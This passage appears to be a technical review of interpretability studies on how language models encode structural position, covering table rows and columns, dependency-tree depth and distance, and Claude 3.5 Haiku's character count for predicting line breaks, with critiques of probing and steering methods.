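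To test whether the model uses the count, Zhang and colleagues swapped two rows or two columns of a table and kept the question the same. They then patched the outputs of selected attention heads from the original table into the run on the swapped one. They measured the result by d, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the alternative:

effect = (d_patched − d_swapped) ÷ (d_original − d_swapped).

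An effect of zero means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of one means it fully restored the original preference. For each coordinate, the researchers patched two sets of 20 heads, those that best encoded the coordinate at the cells and those that best encoded it at the delimiters.

| Coordinate | Heads chosen at cells | Heads chosen at delimiters |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 0.006 | 0.527 |
| Column | 0.025 | 0.958 |

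Zhang and colleagues conclude that the count originates at the delimiters. But they patched both sets of heads at the target cell, so the experiment compares heads, not positions in the text. It shows that the heads that best encode the column at the pipes also strongly affect how the model uses the target cell. Patching the hidden states at the pipes would test more directly whether the count originates there.

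In another experiment, the researchers inserted extra tokens into the target row. Without them, Qwen3-4B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly.

| Inserted tokens | Accuracy, inserted before the target column | Accuracy, inserted after it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pipes | 26.2% | 68.8% |
| Random characters of the same token length | 66.5% | 68.0% |

The model depends on delimiters to locate columns, rather than on the number of tokens since the line break. Random characters before the target did far less damage than pipes, but they should have done about as much if the model were using distance.

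The model could have counted the pipes correctly and still had low accuracy when extra pipes were added. If Bob's row reads "Bob | | pear | milk | Oslo | dog", its third cell is "pear", so a model that counts pipes correctly will answer "pear", which the scoring treats as an error. The strongest evidence for counting would be wrong answers that mostly match what a correct count predicts, but Zhang and colleagues report only the accuracy.

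The model's count becomes less reliable in large tables, whatever it is counting. The probes' predictions drifted further from the true row and column as the tables grew. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, found a matching pattern in the answers of three small models. Their tables all had 256 cells but ranged from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. On the widest tables, written row by row, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose a cell in the correct row for 69.0% of the questions but in the correct column for only 4.0%. Choosing cells at random would give 25% and 1.6%.

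A wide table also puts more text between a header and its cells, so width alone may not be the cause. Ma and colleagues wrote the same tables column by column, with each header next to its own values. This raised accuracy on the widest tables by 35 to 59 percentage points. On the tallest tables, the models now tended to get the column right but the row wrong. In both formats, they got wrong the coordinate that they could find only by matching positions across separate stretches of text. The study measured only the models' answers, so it can't show whether the hidden states of distant columns lie closer together or are noisier.

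### Moving the answer by whole columns

A linear probe can't show equal steps, so the case for a straight line rests on steering. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the hidden state at each column header from the one at the next header to the right. They averaged these differences over 100 tables and called the result the unit shift vector v. They then changed the hidden state h at a header to

h′ = h + kαv,

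where k is the number of columns to move and α is a fixed coefficient. If the question is about Bob's drink, the model matches "drink" to its header. With k = 1, the header should seem to stand one column further right, and the model should read "Oslo" instead of "milk".

According to Zhang and colleagues, multiplying v by k consistently steered the model to the column k places away. They also extracted a separate vector for each distance, for example by averaging the differences between headers four columns apart, and compared it with the sum of two vectors for shorter distances. The table gives the effects in Qwen3-4B.

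| Move | Direct vector | Sum of two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 columns right | 1.079 | 1.169 (1 + 3) |
| 3 columns right | 0.467 | 0.479 (1 + 2) |
| 2 columns right | 0.454 | 0.499 (1 + 1) |
| 1 column right | 0.197 | 0.282 (2 − 1) |
| 1 column left | 0.301 | 0.280 (1 − 2) |
| 2 columns left | 0.310 | 0.301 (−1 − 1) |
| 3 columns left | 0.361 | 0.350 (−1 − 2) |
| 4 columns left | 0.367 | 0.357 (−1 − 3) |

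The sums worked about as well as the direct vectors, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the columns form a linear subspace. But most of the effects are small. An effect of zero means that the model prefers the original column's value as strongly as before. If an effect of one means that it prefers the new value as strongly as it had preferred the original, as in the patching experiments, then at about 0.5 it prefers neither. Only the move four columns to the right exceeds that level, so after the other moves, including the move by a single column, the model on average still preferred the original value.

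The effect can also rise without any shift to the intended column. It depends on the difference between two logits, so a vector that only lowers the logit of the original answer raises the score for every possible target. Random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from this, but Zhang and colleagues report no such control. The control is more important because they used a coefficient of α = 8. On an evenly spaced line, adding v once should move the header by one column, but they added 8v for each column and intervened in layers 17 to 23.

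The leftward moves look most like a general disturbance, because their effect is nearly the same for one column (0.301) as for four (0.367). The geometry of the columns doesn't easily explain why the leftward moves are weaker than most of the rightward ones, since the average difference between headers four columns apart has the same length in both directions and only changes sign. The asymmetry must involve how the later layers respond to the vectors, or how the disturbance affects columns on the two sides. It reverses for moves of one column, where moving left had a larger effect than moving right.

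### Five columns on a half circle

Even if all the effects had been large, adding vectors would be a poor test of whether the columns lie on a straight line, because the differences between points on a curve also add up. Zhang and colleagues also averaged each vector over many starting columns, which hides curvature.

Suppose the five columns of the example table lie on the half circle from the first section, 45 degrees apart:

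| Column | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| 1 (name) | (1, 0) |
| 2 (fruit) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 3 (drink) | (0, 1) |
| 4 (city) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 5 (pet) | (−1, 0) |

The four steps between neighbouring columns point in four different directions. The first two go up and the last two go down by the same amounts, so the second coordinate cancels in the average step, which is (−0.5, 0). The average step over two columns is (−1.14, 0), over three columns (−1.71, 0) and over four columns (−2, 0). These averages all point in the same direction, as they would if the columns were on a line.

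Their lengths nearly add up too. Two one-column vectors sum to (−1, 0), 12% shorter than the direct two-column vector. A one-column and a three-column vector sum to (−2.21, 0), 10% longer than the direct four-column vector. Several deviations in Zhang and colleagues' results are at least as large, and the sum for four columns to the right had an effect 8% larger than that of the direct vector. A code on a half circle could therefore pass the composition test.

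The curve becomes visible if we follow single moves. Starting from column 1, the average one-column step behaves as follows:

| Steps added | Result | Nearest column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | All five, at a distance of 1 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0) | 5 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | 5, reached exactly |

Only the longest move lands exactly on its target. Success at the largest distance is therefore compatible with a curve, and moves to the columns in between are a better test of claim 4. In Qwen3-4B, these are the moves with weak effects.

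If the later layers compared columns by squared distance, the direct vectors on the half circle would have average effects of 0.43, 0.65, 0.85 and 1.00 for moves of one to four columns. On an evenly spaced line, the effect would be the same at every distance. The measured effects rise steeply with distance for moves to the right, as on a curve, but stay almost flat for moves to the left, as on a line. A half circle would give the same effects in both directions, so it doesn't explain the results either.

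A clearer experiment would record which column the model reads after each number of steps, as Dai and colleagues did for boxes in a list. Starting from each column separately would also show whether the steps work equally well in the middle and at the edges. On the half circle, adding the average step to column 2 gives a point closest to column 3, but adding it to column 1 gives a point still closest to column 1.

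### Curved rows and columns in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents row and column positions in tables along curves. In 20 Markdown tables, they identified groups of features that respond to separators in particular rows or columns. They then trained probes on larger synthetic tables to predict the row and column index, and compared the probes' vectors for different indices. Reduced to three dimensions, these vectors traced a curve like the seam of a baseball.

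The vectors also showed a pattern called ringing. Each column's vector is similar to those of its neighbours, points away from those of columns somewhat further off, and becomes more similar again to those of columns beyond them. Points on a straight line can't produce this pattern, because if we measure from the middle of the line, columns on the same side have a cosine of 1 with each other and −1 with those on the other side.

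The two studies differ in their models, column ranges and methods. The methods alone could explain the disagreement, because neither of Zhang and colleagues' tests can rule out a curve. The linear probe for Haiku's character count scored even higher than their column probe, although that count lies on a curve. The composition test can also succeed on a curve, as the half circle shows.

The other method may exaggerate curvature, because a classifier gives more weight to directions in which hidden states with the same label vary little. Suppose the columns' average hidden states lie almost on a line but bend slightly in a second direction, where the scatter around each average is ten times smaller. The ideal linear classifier divides by the variance of the scatter, so the bend would appear a hundred times larger relative to the line in its vectors. For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues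 also found ringing in the average hidden states, but for tables they show only the probes. They also report no interventions on row or column indices, so their result describes vectors that can be used to read the index, which may not be directions the model uses.

The range of columns may also matter, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. If 100 columns were spread evenly over a half circle, any 20 neighbouring ones would cover about 35 degrees. A linear probe would fit those 20 almost perfectly, and the direction from one column to the next would turn by only about 33 degrees between the first step and the last. Zhang and colleagues' tables had at most 20 columns. Gurnee and colleagues describe their tables as larger, but their text doesn't give the range. In the same model, they found only moderate curvature in counts from 1 to 15 near the output, which is consistent with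 an effect of range.

A difference between the models is harder to establish. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* studied table position and three other ordered quantities in two Gemma models and in Qwen3-4B, the main model in the cell-location study. Quantities that a model can compute from the current token formed one-dimensional curves, while those that require information from several positions had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. A column number depends on all the delimiters since the line break, so it seems to belong to the second group. If so, Qwen3-4B's column representation would be more complicated than a line or a single smooth curve, and the model would not be an exception with a straight code.

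## Are depth and distance in a tree stored in a linear subspace?

An item's place in a list and a cell's column in a row are counts that rise as the text goes on, but position in a tree doesn't follow the text in this way. Linguists often describe a sentence as a dependency tree, in which every word except the root (usually the main verb) depends on another word, called its head. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root, and the tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

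*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" comes right before "was", but they are four links apart in the parse tree, because the path between them runs through "to", "went" and "chef". "Chef" comes six words before "was" but is only one link away.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such trees in ELMo and BERT, two models from 2018. Their probe is a matrix B that maps each hidden state linearly to a new vector. If hᵢ is the hidden state at word i and ‖x‖ is the length of a vector x, they wanted

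tree distance between i and j ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

depth of i ≈ ‖Bhᵢ‖².

They fitted one matrix for distance and another for depth, using newspaper sentences with known trees. To rebuild a tree from the predicted distances, they linked all the words of a sentence so that the total distance was as small as possible.

| What the tree is based on | Correct links | Correct root | Rank correlation for depth |
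|---|---|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| The same vectors after a network with random weights | 59.8% | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% | 0.89 |

Both trained models did much better than the baselines at finding links. The depth scores are less impressive because word vectors without any context already gave a correlation of 0.56. Articles are usually deep in the tree and main verbs are at the top, so a probe can partly predict depth from the word itself.

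### A tree of three words

In "Alice eats the apple", "eats" is the root, "apple" depends on "eats", and "the" depends on "apple". These three words fit the formulas exactly if B maps them to the following points:

| Word | Point | Squared length | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| eats | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| apple | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| the | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The squared distances also match the tree. They are 1 between "eats" and "apple", 1 between "apple" and "the", and 2 between "eats" and "the". The two links are at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up. On an evenly spaced line, the words would be at 0, 1 and 2, and the squared lengths of their vectors would be 0, 1 and 4.

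Depth is therefore a squared length, not a coordinate on a line. In this sentence the sum of the two coordinates also happens to equal the depth, but another sentence could place the same tree at (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −1). The squared lengths and distances would be the same, but the sums would be 0, −1 and −2. No linear probe fits both sentences, because a weighted sum that equals 1 at (1, 0) equals −1 at (−1, 0). So the structural probe can recover depth even if depth is not linearly decodable.

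"Alice" needs a third direction, since it is one link from "eats", two from "apple" and three from "the". In general, an exact match for a sentence of n words takes n − 1 orthogonal directions. When Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions B maps into, accuracy stopped improving at 64 to 128 dimensions, in models whose hidden states have 768 or 1,024. That is a small part of the space, but far more than the few dimensions researchers found for places in a list.

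Hewitt and Manning got better results with squared distances than with plain ones and left the reason open, but it may be geometric. If a word has three dependents, each is one link from the word and two from each of the others. For plain distances to match these counts, the word would have to be exactly halfway between every two of its dependents, which is impossible for three separate points. For squared distances to match them, the three links only need to be at right angles to each other.

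### Adding the type of a link

The structural probe can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because both sentences link the same pairs of words. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added direction to distance. Like the structural probe, their polar probe is a linear map, but they also trained it to make the difference vectors parallel for links of the same type, such as verb to subject, and orthogonal for links of different types. They classified a new link by comparing its vector with the average vector for each type. The closest match gives the type, and the sign of the cosine shows which word is the head.

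The polar probe worked best at layer 16 in all three models tested in detail. It correctly identified a link along with its type and direction for 62.9% of links in Llama 2 7B, 60.6% in Mistral 7B and 70.2% in BERT-large. It rebuilt the bare tree as well as the structural probe did. In Llama 2, it worked best with a 128-dimensional space. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights separated link types no better than chance.

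The two goals conflict when a link type repeats. In "big red car", both adjectives depend on "car" in the same way. If the same vector led from "car" to each adjective, the adjectives would be at the same point, and the squared distance between them would be 0 instead of 2. In a chain of two links of the same type, the squared distance between the ends would be 4 instead of 2. A polar code can therefore only approximate such trees.

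### Where the probes fail

Average scores over ordinary text reveal little about which links a probe gets right. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) therefore tested both probes on sentences that vary one property at a time. As a baseline, they measured distances between the original hidden states, without a trained map.

| Example | What changes | Accuracy for subject and verb |
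|---|---|---|
| The mouse quickly and silently moves | Words between subject and verb | Falls by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, at a distance of three words |
| The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Depth, at a constant word distance | Falls with depth, then partly recovers in the last clause |
| The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Inner pairs are deeper but closer together | Higher for the inner pairs |
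| The mouse by the cat moves | Another noun stands next to the verb | Wrong trees outnumber correct ones |

In the third kind of sentence, the baseline did as well as the trained probes on the innermost pair, "fox" and "protects", which are adjacent. In ordinary text, the probes were far more accurate than the baseline overall, but their advantage disappeared for links at depth 10. The predictability of the words made little difference.

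A probe's accuracy may drop with word distance because the probe reads word distance, or because long links are harder for the model to work out. The fourth kind of sentence is stronger evidence that the probe reads word distance, since there it tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as "mouse", as one would expect if closeness in the text counted as evidence of a link. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that the probe's training may be at fault, since most links in its training sentences join neighbouring words. If so, the model could hold a better tree than the probe recovers.

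Surface distance is thus a confound for trees, just as token index is for lists. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured its importance by scoring the structural probe separately on 42 grammatical relations. In BERT-base, three properties of the relations accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy between them: the average word distance on a logarithmic scale, its spread, and the variety of words that can serve as the head. Four other models gave similar results. Greater variety of heads lowered accuracy, so the probe's success also depends on content, which would not be expected if the tree code were purely abstract.

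However, word distance can't explain everything the probes detect. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, compared three questions: "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In each, the subject and verb of the inner clause are one link apart in the tree. In most layers of all 13 models, the structural probe put them closer together in the third question than in the first, although the two words are adjacent in both. It put them farther apart in the second. The differences were about 5–20% of the typical probe distance.

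The questions also differ in their words, so Chen and Chin patched in the hidden state of a different main verb and left the text unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, this changed the probe's distance between the inner subject and verb in one direction and its distance between "what" and the inner subject in the other. The hidden states therefore contain information about clauses that neither word distance nor tree distance captures, and the probe's output is not a clean measurement of tree distance.

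This patch changed the probe's reading, but Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' answers depend on it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that they do. It compared 32 models and found that the accuracy of syntax probes did not clearly predict how often a model preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

### Paths through a drawn tree

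In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied trees that a model has to use to answer a prompt. Each prompt contained a drawing of a binary tree with three or seven randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another. In half of the 1,000 examples, the path had to continue to a third node. The researchers collected the hidden states at the node labels in the model's final answer and reduced them to their first ten principal components, which held about 90% of the variance in most layers.

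They then fitted two probes. The first maps the states into two to five dimensions, where straight-line distance should equal tree distance. The second is an ordinary linear probe for depth, which directly tests whether depth is linearly decodable. The table gives each model's best layer.

| Model | Correct paths | Mean squared error for distance, five dimensions | Correlation for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
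| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

The first three are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Distance was easier to read in the larger ones, and in the 14B model two dimensions worked almost as well as five, with an error of 0.41. Depth was hard to read in every model. A correlation of 0.42 means a linear prediction accounts for at most 18% of the variance.

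The good result for distance may come from the order of the answer rather than the tree. Suppose node 5 is the root and its children are 0 and 3. The children of 0 are 6 and 2, and the children of 3 are 4 and 1. The shortest path from 6 to 4 is "6 0 5 3 4". On such a path, the tree distance between two nodes equals how many places apart they are in the answer. If the hidden states recorded only that order, at equal steps along a line, a distance probe would predict the distance between every pair on the path correctly with a single dimension.

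Only paths that double back can separate distance in the tree from distance in the answer. The path from 6 to 2 and on to 5 is "6 0 2 0 5", in which the first and last nodes are four places apart but only two links apart. Dawes and colleagues show selected examples of such paths but don't score them separately. Their control shuffles the tree's nodes, which breaks the link to both the tree and the order of the answer. Depth has no equally simple shortcut, since it falls to zero and rises again on the path from 6 to 4. That may partly explain why the depth probes did so much worse.

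### Removing the subspace

Dawes and colleagues tested whether the 14B reasoning model needs these directions by setting its hidden state at layer 31 to zero along the five dimensions for distance and the one for depth. On problems the model had originally solved, accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the first six principal components of the states in its reasoning. Accuracy fell even more when they removed the first six principal components of the states at the node labels.

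That last comparison weakens the case that hierarchy is what matters, because removing six directions chosen without reference to the tree did more damage than removing the probes' subspace. The probes' subspace lies inside the ten leading components of the same states, so removing it may delete much of what distinguishes the nodes. A better control would remove six random directions from within those ten components. Dawes and colleagues also found that the probes improved considerably with up to 50 components, but removing the resulting subspace had less effect on the output. The information about the tree is therefore not confined to the low-dimensional subspace they removed.

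The subspace was stable across the data, as probes trained on five separate parts found similar directions. Distance probes trained on trees with two or three levels still worked on trees with four or five, but depth probes reached a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3 on these deeper trees. Dawes and colleagues suggest this is because measuring distance only requires comparing two nodes, while measuring depth requires a stable reference to the root.

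The researchers also applied the probes to GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The problems don't come with a tree, so another language model judged which steps of a written solution depended on which earlier ones. They measured depth and distance in the resulting graph and averaged the hidden states over each step.

| Measurement | 14B reasoning model | 14B chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for distance | 0.29 | 0.26 |
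| Correlation for depth | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy lost after removing the distance subspace | 5.5 points | 33.8 points |
| Accuracy lost after removing a random subspace of the same size | 2.7 points | 6.2 points |

Probes for distance explained at most 8% of the variance. Depth was easier to recover, but steps that depend on earlier steps also come later in the text, so a probe that tracked only a step's place in the solution would often give the right depth. Dawes and colleagues note that depth is easier to recover in the chat model's solutions, which are shorter and more often link a step to the one just before it. They attribute that model's large loss of accuracy to fragile computation rather than a stronger encoding of hierarchy.

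### From links to the four claims

For syntax, linear decodability (claim 1) holds only in a modified form. A linear map places words that are close in the syntax tree near each other, but estimating their distance requires comparing two hidden states and squaring the result, instead of reading a position linearly from one. When researchers used an ordinary linear probe to test for depth in drawn trees, the signal was weak.

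The evidence for a low-dimensional subspace that affects behaviour (claim 2) is incomplete, because none of these studies changed a node's depth in the hidden state and checked whether the model then behaved as if the node were one level higher or lower. The polar probe partly supports a shared additive offset (claim 3), since links of one type point in roughly the same direction whatever the words. But that offset is specific to a grammatical relation rather than to a level of the tree.

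None of this evidence supports a straight-line code (claim 4) for depth. If squared distances match a tree exactly, each link has its own direction, so going one level deeper means moving in a different direction at each word.

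## How does a model store a long count, such as the characters in a line?

The tables in the steering experiments had at most twenty columns, and a short piece of a curve can look straight. A count in the hundreds is a better test of whether the representation is a straight line. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a detailed study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents one such count, the number of characters since the last line break.

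### Predicting the end of a line

Source code, email archives and court rulings often have a maximum line width. In such text, a model has to predict a line break wherever the next word would not fit on the line.

One test text, with lines of at most 50 characters, describes engineers choosing a chemical element. Its unfinished last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum", but the line already has 42 characters, and the word would add ten more with its space and full stop. Haiku predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, and Haiku predicts "tin".

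The model receives a sequence of token indices, which don't show how many characters each token has, and the text doesn't include the line's character limit. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the limit from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet produced.

The structural position here is the number of characters since the last line break, including those of the current token. It differs from the token position and from the number of tokens in the line because tokens vary in length. Gurnee and colleagues removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed width. They used widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Haiku predicted the new line breaks with high probability from the third line on.

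Varying the width also separates the count from the fraction of the line that has passed. The 30th character of a line is at the end when lines are 30 characters wide, but only a fifth of the way through when they are 150 wide.

### A near-perfect probe on a curved code

A linear probe on the hidden states after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, so the count is linearly decodable (claim 1).

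Token count alone could account for some of that R². Tokens in these texts average about 4.5 characters. If their lengths have a standard deviation of 2.5, a probe given only the number of tokens since the line break would already reach about 0.95. The stronger evidence that Haiku counts characters is the way its attention heads correct for long and short tokens, described below.

The probe doesn't show how the counts are arranged either. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and computed the principal components of the 150 averages. If the averages lay on a straight line, the first component would hold all of the variance. In Haiku, it took six components to hold 95%. In the first three, the averages form a curve resembling a helix, and in the next three, a more complicated twist.

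The cosines between the averages also show the ringing that the same study found for table columns. Points on a straight line can't produce this ringing, so a straight-line code (claim 4) fails for the character count despite the high R², as it did for the half circle.

The probe's accuracy does not show this. If each width contributes the same number of tokens, an R² of 0.985 corresponds to a typical error of about four characters. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier with a separate output for each of the 150 counts, which doesn't assume that the counts lie along a straight line. Its typical error was five characters.

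The researchers had started with one-dimensional linear probes and made little progress. They later realised that they had been probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. A dictionary of ten million sparse features helped them. Each feature is a learned vector with an activation that is zero for most inputs, and adding up the few active vectors approximately rebuilds the hidden state.

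Ten of these features track the character count, each active only within one range of counts. The ranges widen as the count grows, and they overlap, so two or three features are usually active at once. At the word "called" in the aluminum text, for example, one feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters is active together with another for 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons in animal brains that fire when the animal is in a particular location.

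The features and the curve describe the same representation. The ten feature vectors lie along the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring vectors represent the points between them. Rebuilding the hidden states from these ten features alone closely reproduced the 150 averages, with slight kinks at the feature vectors. Dictionaries of other sizes contained features with very similar ranges, so the division into ranges is not specific to one training run.

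### Editing the count

To test whether the model uses this subspace, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the hidden state's coordinates along the leading components of the averages in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but hardly changed elsewhere. As a baseline, they removed a random subspace of the same size. General damage to the hidden state should have harmed other predictions too, so the selective effect is good evidence that the subspace carries the count.

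They then changed the count in the aluminum text. If μ_c is the average hidden state for count c, the edited state is

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They applied the edit in three adjacent early layers at the last two tokens, "also" and "called". They set the count at "also" six characters lower than at "called" to keep the two counts consistent. Varying c changed whether Haiku predicted a line break, even when they restricted the edit to the six-dimensional subspace.

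The six dimensions for 150 positions in these experiments are much stronger evidence for claim 2 than three dimensions for four facts. The second experiment also gives some support to a shared additive offset (claim 3), because its averages came from other texts. But it used a single prompt, and some features suggest that the offset is not fully shared. Of three features that respond to about 20 to 45 characters, one is active at all line widths, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly when the line is close to its end, so the vector for the 30th character must depend somewhat on the width of the text.

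The edit doesn't test whether the steps between counts are equal, because every count has its own average. Replacing μ_c − μ₄₂ with (c − 42)u, where u is the same vector for every count, would test claim 4.

### How attention heads build the curve

Each token's input embedding encodes the token's length. To get the count, the model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Attention heads in the first two layers do most of this addition, and the MLPs contribute only about a quarter as much as the heads.

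An attention head takes a weighted average of earlier tokens, so it can't directly produce a sum. Gurnee and colleagues found that the counting heads use the last line break as a reference point. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the line break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. The share that remains on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens ago the line began.

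One head in the first layer attends to the line break for about four tokens. While it does, its output raises the estimate for counts between 5 and 20 and lowers it for counts between 30 and 80. Once its attention has moved away completely, the output favours a count of about 40, the total length of eight average tokens. The head lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

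Each head in the first layer writes along nearly a single direction. The curve comes from adding the outputs of several heads that switch at different distances from the line break. Suppose one head moves the hidden state along (1, 0) during the first four tokens, and another moves it along (0, 1) during the next four. The sum first moves right and then turns upwards, although neither head's output bends. The outputs of five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and those of eleven heads from the first two layers predicted it with an R² of 0.97.

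If this account is right, a token that draws the heads' attention away from the line break should disturb the count. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to source code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the model's line-break prediction.

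As a control, they inserted 180 different two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from its original 0.79, but a line break remained the most likely prediction. A few strings lowered it much more, and most of these looked like code or delimiters. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower the probability more. This supports the proposed mechanism without relying on any probe or subspace.

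### Turning one curve against another

A count of 42 characters is of little use without the line's limit. At each line break, Haiku's hidden state represents the width of the line that just ended, on a separate curve. The current token holds the count and an earlier line break holds the width, so an attention head has to compare the two.

Some attention heads compare the character count with the line width by rotation. Gurnee and colleagues trained one set of probes for the count and another for the width. In the residual stream, the probe vector for a count was most similar to the one for the same width, with a cosine of only about 0.25. They then passed the count vectors through a head's query weights and the width vectors through its key weights. In what they call boundary heads, this raised the cosine to nearly 1 at a width slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer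 showed almost no such structure.

A simplified example with two flat circles shows why this works for any width. Let every character correspond to an angle of 2 degrees, so that a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. A head that rotates all counts by 16 degrees aligns the two. For a count i and a width k, the inner product is then

cos(2°·(k − i − 8)).

An attention head attends most strongly to the line break when eight characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 150 characters wide. This signals that the end of the line is near.

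A single head leaves some distances ambiguous because its output rises and then falls. One boundary head in Haiku had about the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The model resolves the ambiguity by using several heads, which rotate the curve by different amounts. Among the heads Gurnee and colleagues examined, one head's output varied most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and between 15 and 20, a second's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15.

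Each head's output is again almost one-dimensional, but the sum of the outputs traces a curve in a plane, along which the points for different numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced. Two principal components held 92% of the variance in the representation of this number. Removing the plane made the model worse at predicting line breaks and affected little else. Replacing the representation with the average one for a different number of remaining characters changed the prediction in the aluminum text.

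### A nearly straight code at the end

Near the output, the model has to compare the number of characters remaining in the line with the length of the next word, and both numbers are now in the same hidden state. At about 90% of the model's depth, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The averages for the two quantities lay in orthogonal subspaces, and each set was only moderately curved.

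With this arrangement, the decision needs no rotation. If both codes were perfectly straight, the relevant part of the hidden state would be i·u + j·v, where i is the number of characters remaining, j is the number the next word needs, and u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. The inner product of this vector with u − v is i − j, and the word fits if the result is zero or more. In the aluminum text, the result is 8 − 10 = −2, so a line break is needed. For "tin" with its space and full stop, the result is 8 − 5 = 3, so the word would fit.

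A plane separates the cases in which the next word fits on the line from those in which it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues took this plane from a three-dimensional projection of the averages and applied it to real text, where it distinguished line breaks from other positions with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen line break scores higher than a randomly chosen position without one, so 0.5 is chance. Some errors come from using only three dimensions, and others from cases in which Haiku expected a different word from the one that followed.

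The same model thus represents position in a line with several geometries. The character count, up to 150, follows a twisting curve through six dimensions, the distance to the end of the line follows a curve within a plane, and the last 15 characters lie close to a straight line. Whether the model stores position linearly depends on the layer and the range of values.

### Two reasons against a single dimension

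Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single dimension would not be enough for the character count.

Storing a count on a single axis makes it hard to compare with the line width. A linear map can rotate a curve in a plane, but it can only stretch points on a single axis, and adding a constant can only shift them. An attention head that compares a count with a width on such axes multiplies the two numbers. In a line 50 characters wide, the product is 2,100 when eight characters remain (42 · 50). In a line 100 characters wide, it reaches 2,100 after only 21 characters, so no fixed threshold for the product can signal the end of both lines.

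This argument doesn't rule out making the comparison with a straight-line code, because the hidden state has other dimensions besides the one for the count. If one of them is roughly constant, the head can form the query (i, 1) and the key (1, −k). Their inner product is i − k, which equals −8 whenever eight characters remain, at any width. But a response based on this product can't peak at a chosen distance from the end of the line, because i − k keeps rising until the line ends. The boundary heads' responses do peak in this way, so the argument explains why Haiku's particular method needs a curve, but not why a model couldn't use another method.

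The other reason is resolution. For the model to tell 41 characters from 42 despite noise, the vectors for neighbouring counts must be at least some distance δ apart. If the vectors lay along a ray from the origin at this spacing, the vector for 150 characters would be 150 times as long as the vector for one. On a circle, 150 points at the same spacing need a radius of only about 24δ, and all the vectors have the same length. Curves that twist into more dimensions can be even more compact.

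Normalisation makes long vectors even less useful. Before each layer processes a hidden state, the model rescales it to a standard size, which preserves mainly its direction. Points far out on a line have almost the same direction from the origin. If a line passes the origin at distance 1, its points at 0 and 1 are 45 degrees apart, but its points at 10 and 11 are only half a degree apart. Rescaling applies to the whole hidden state, so this crowding is severe only if the count makes up a large part of that state.

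If the resolution argument is right, shorter ranges should need less curvature, which agrees with the plane for characters remaining and the nearly straight codes near the output. But the need for resolution can't be the only influence on the geometry, because Zhou's addresses for four facts formed a tetrahedron even though a line would have had ample room for them.

### The same count in open models

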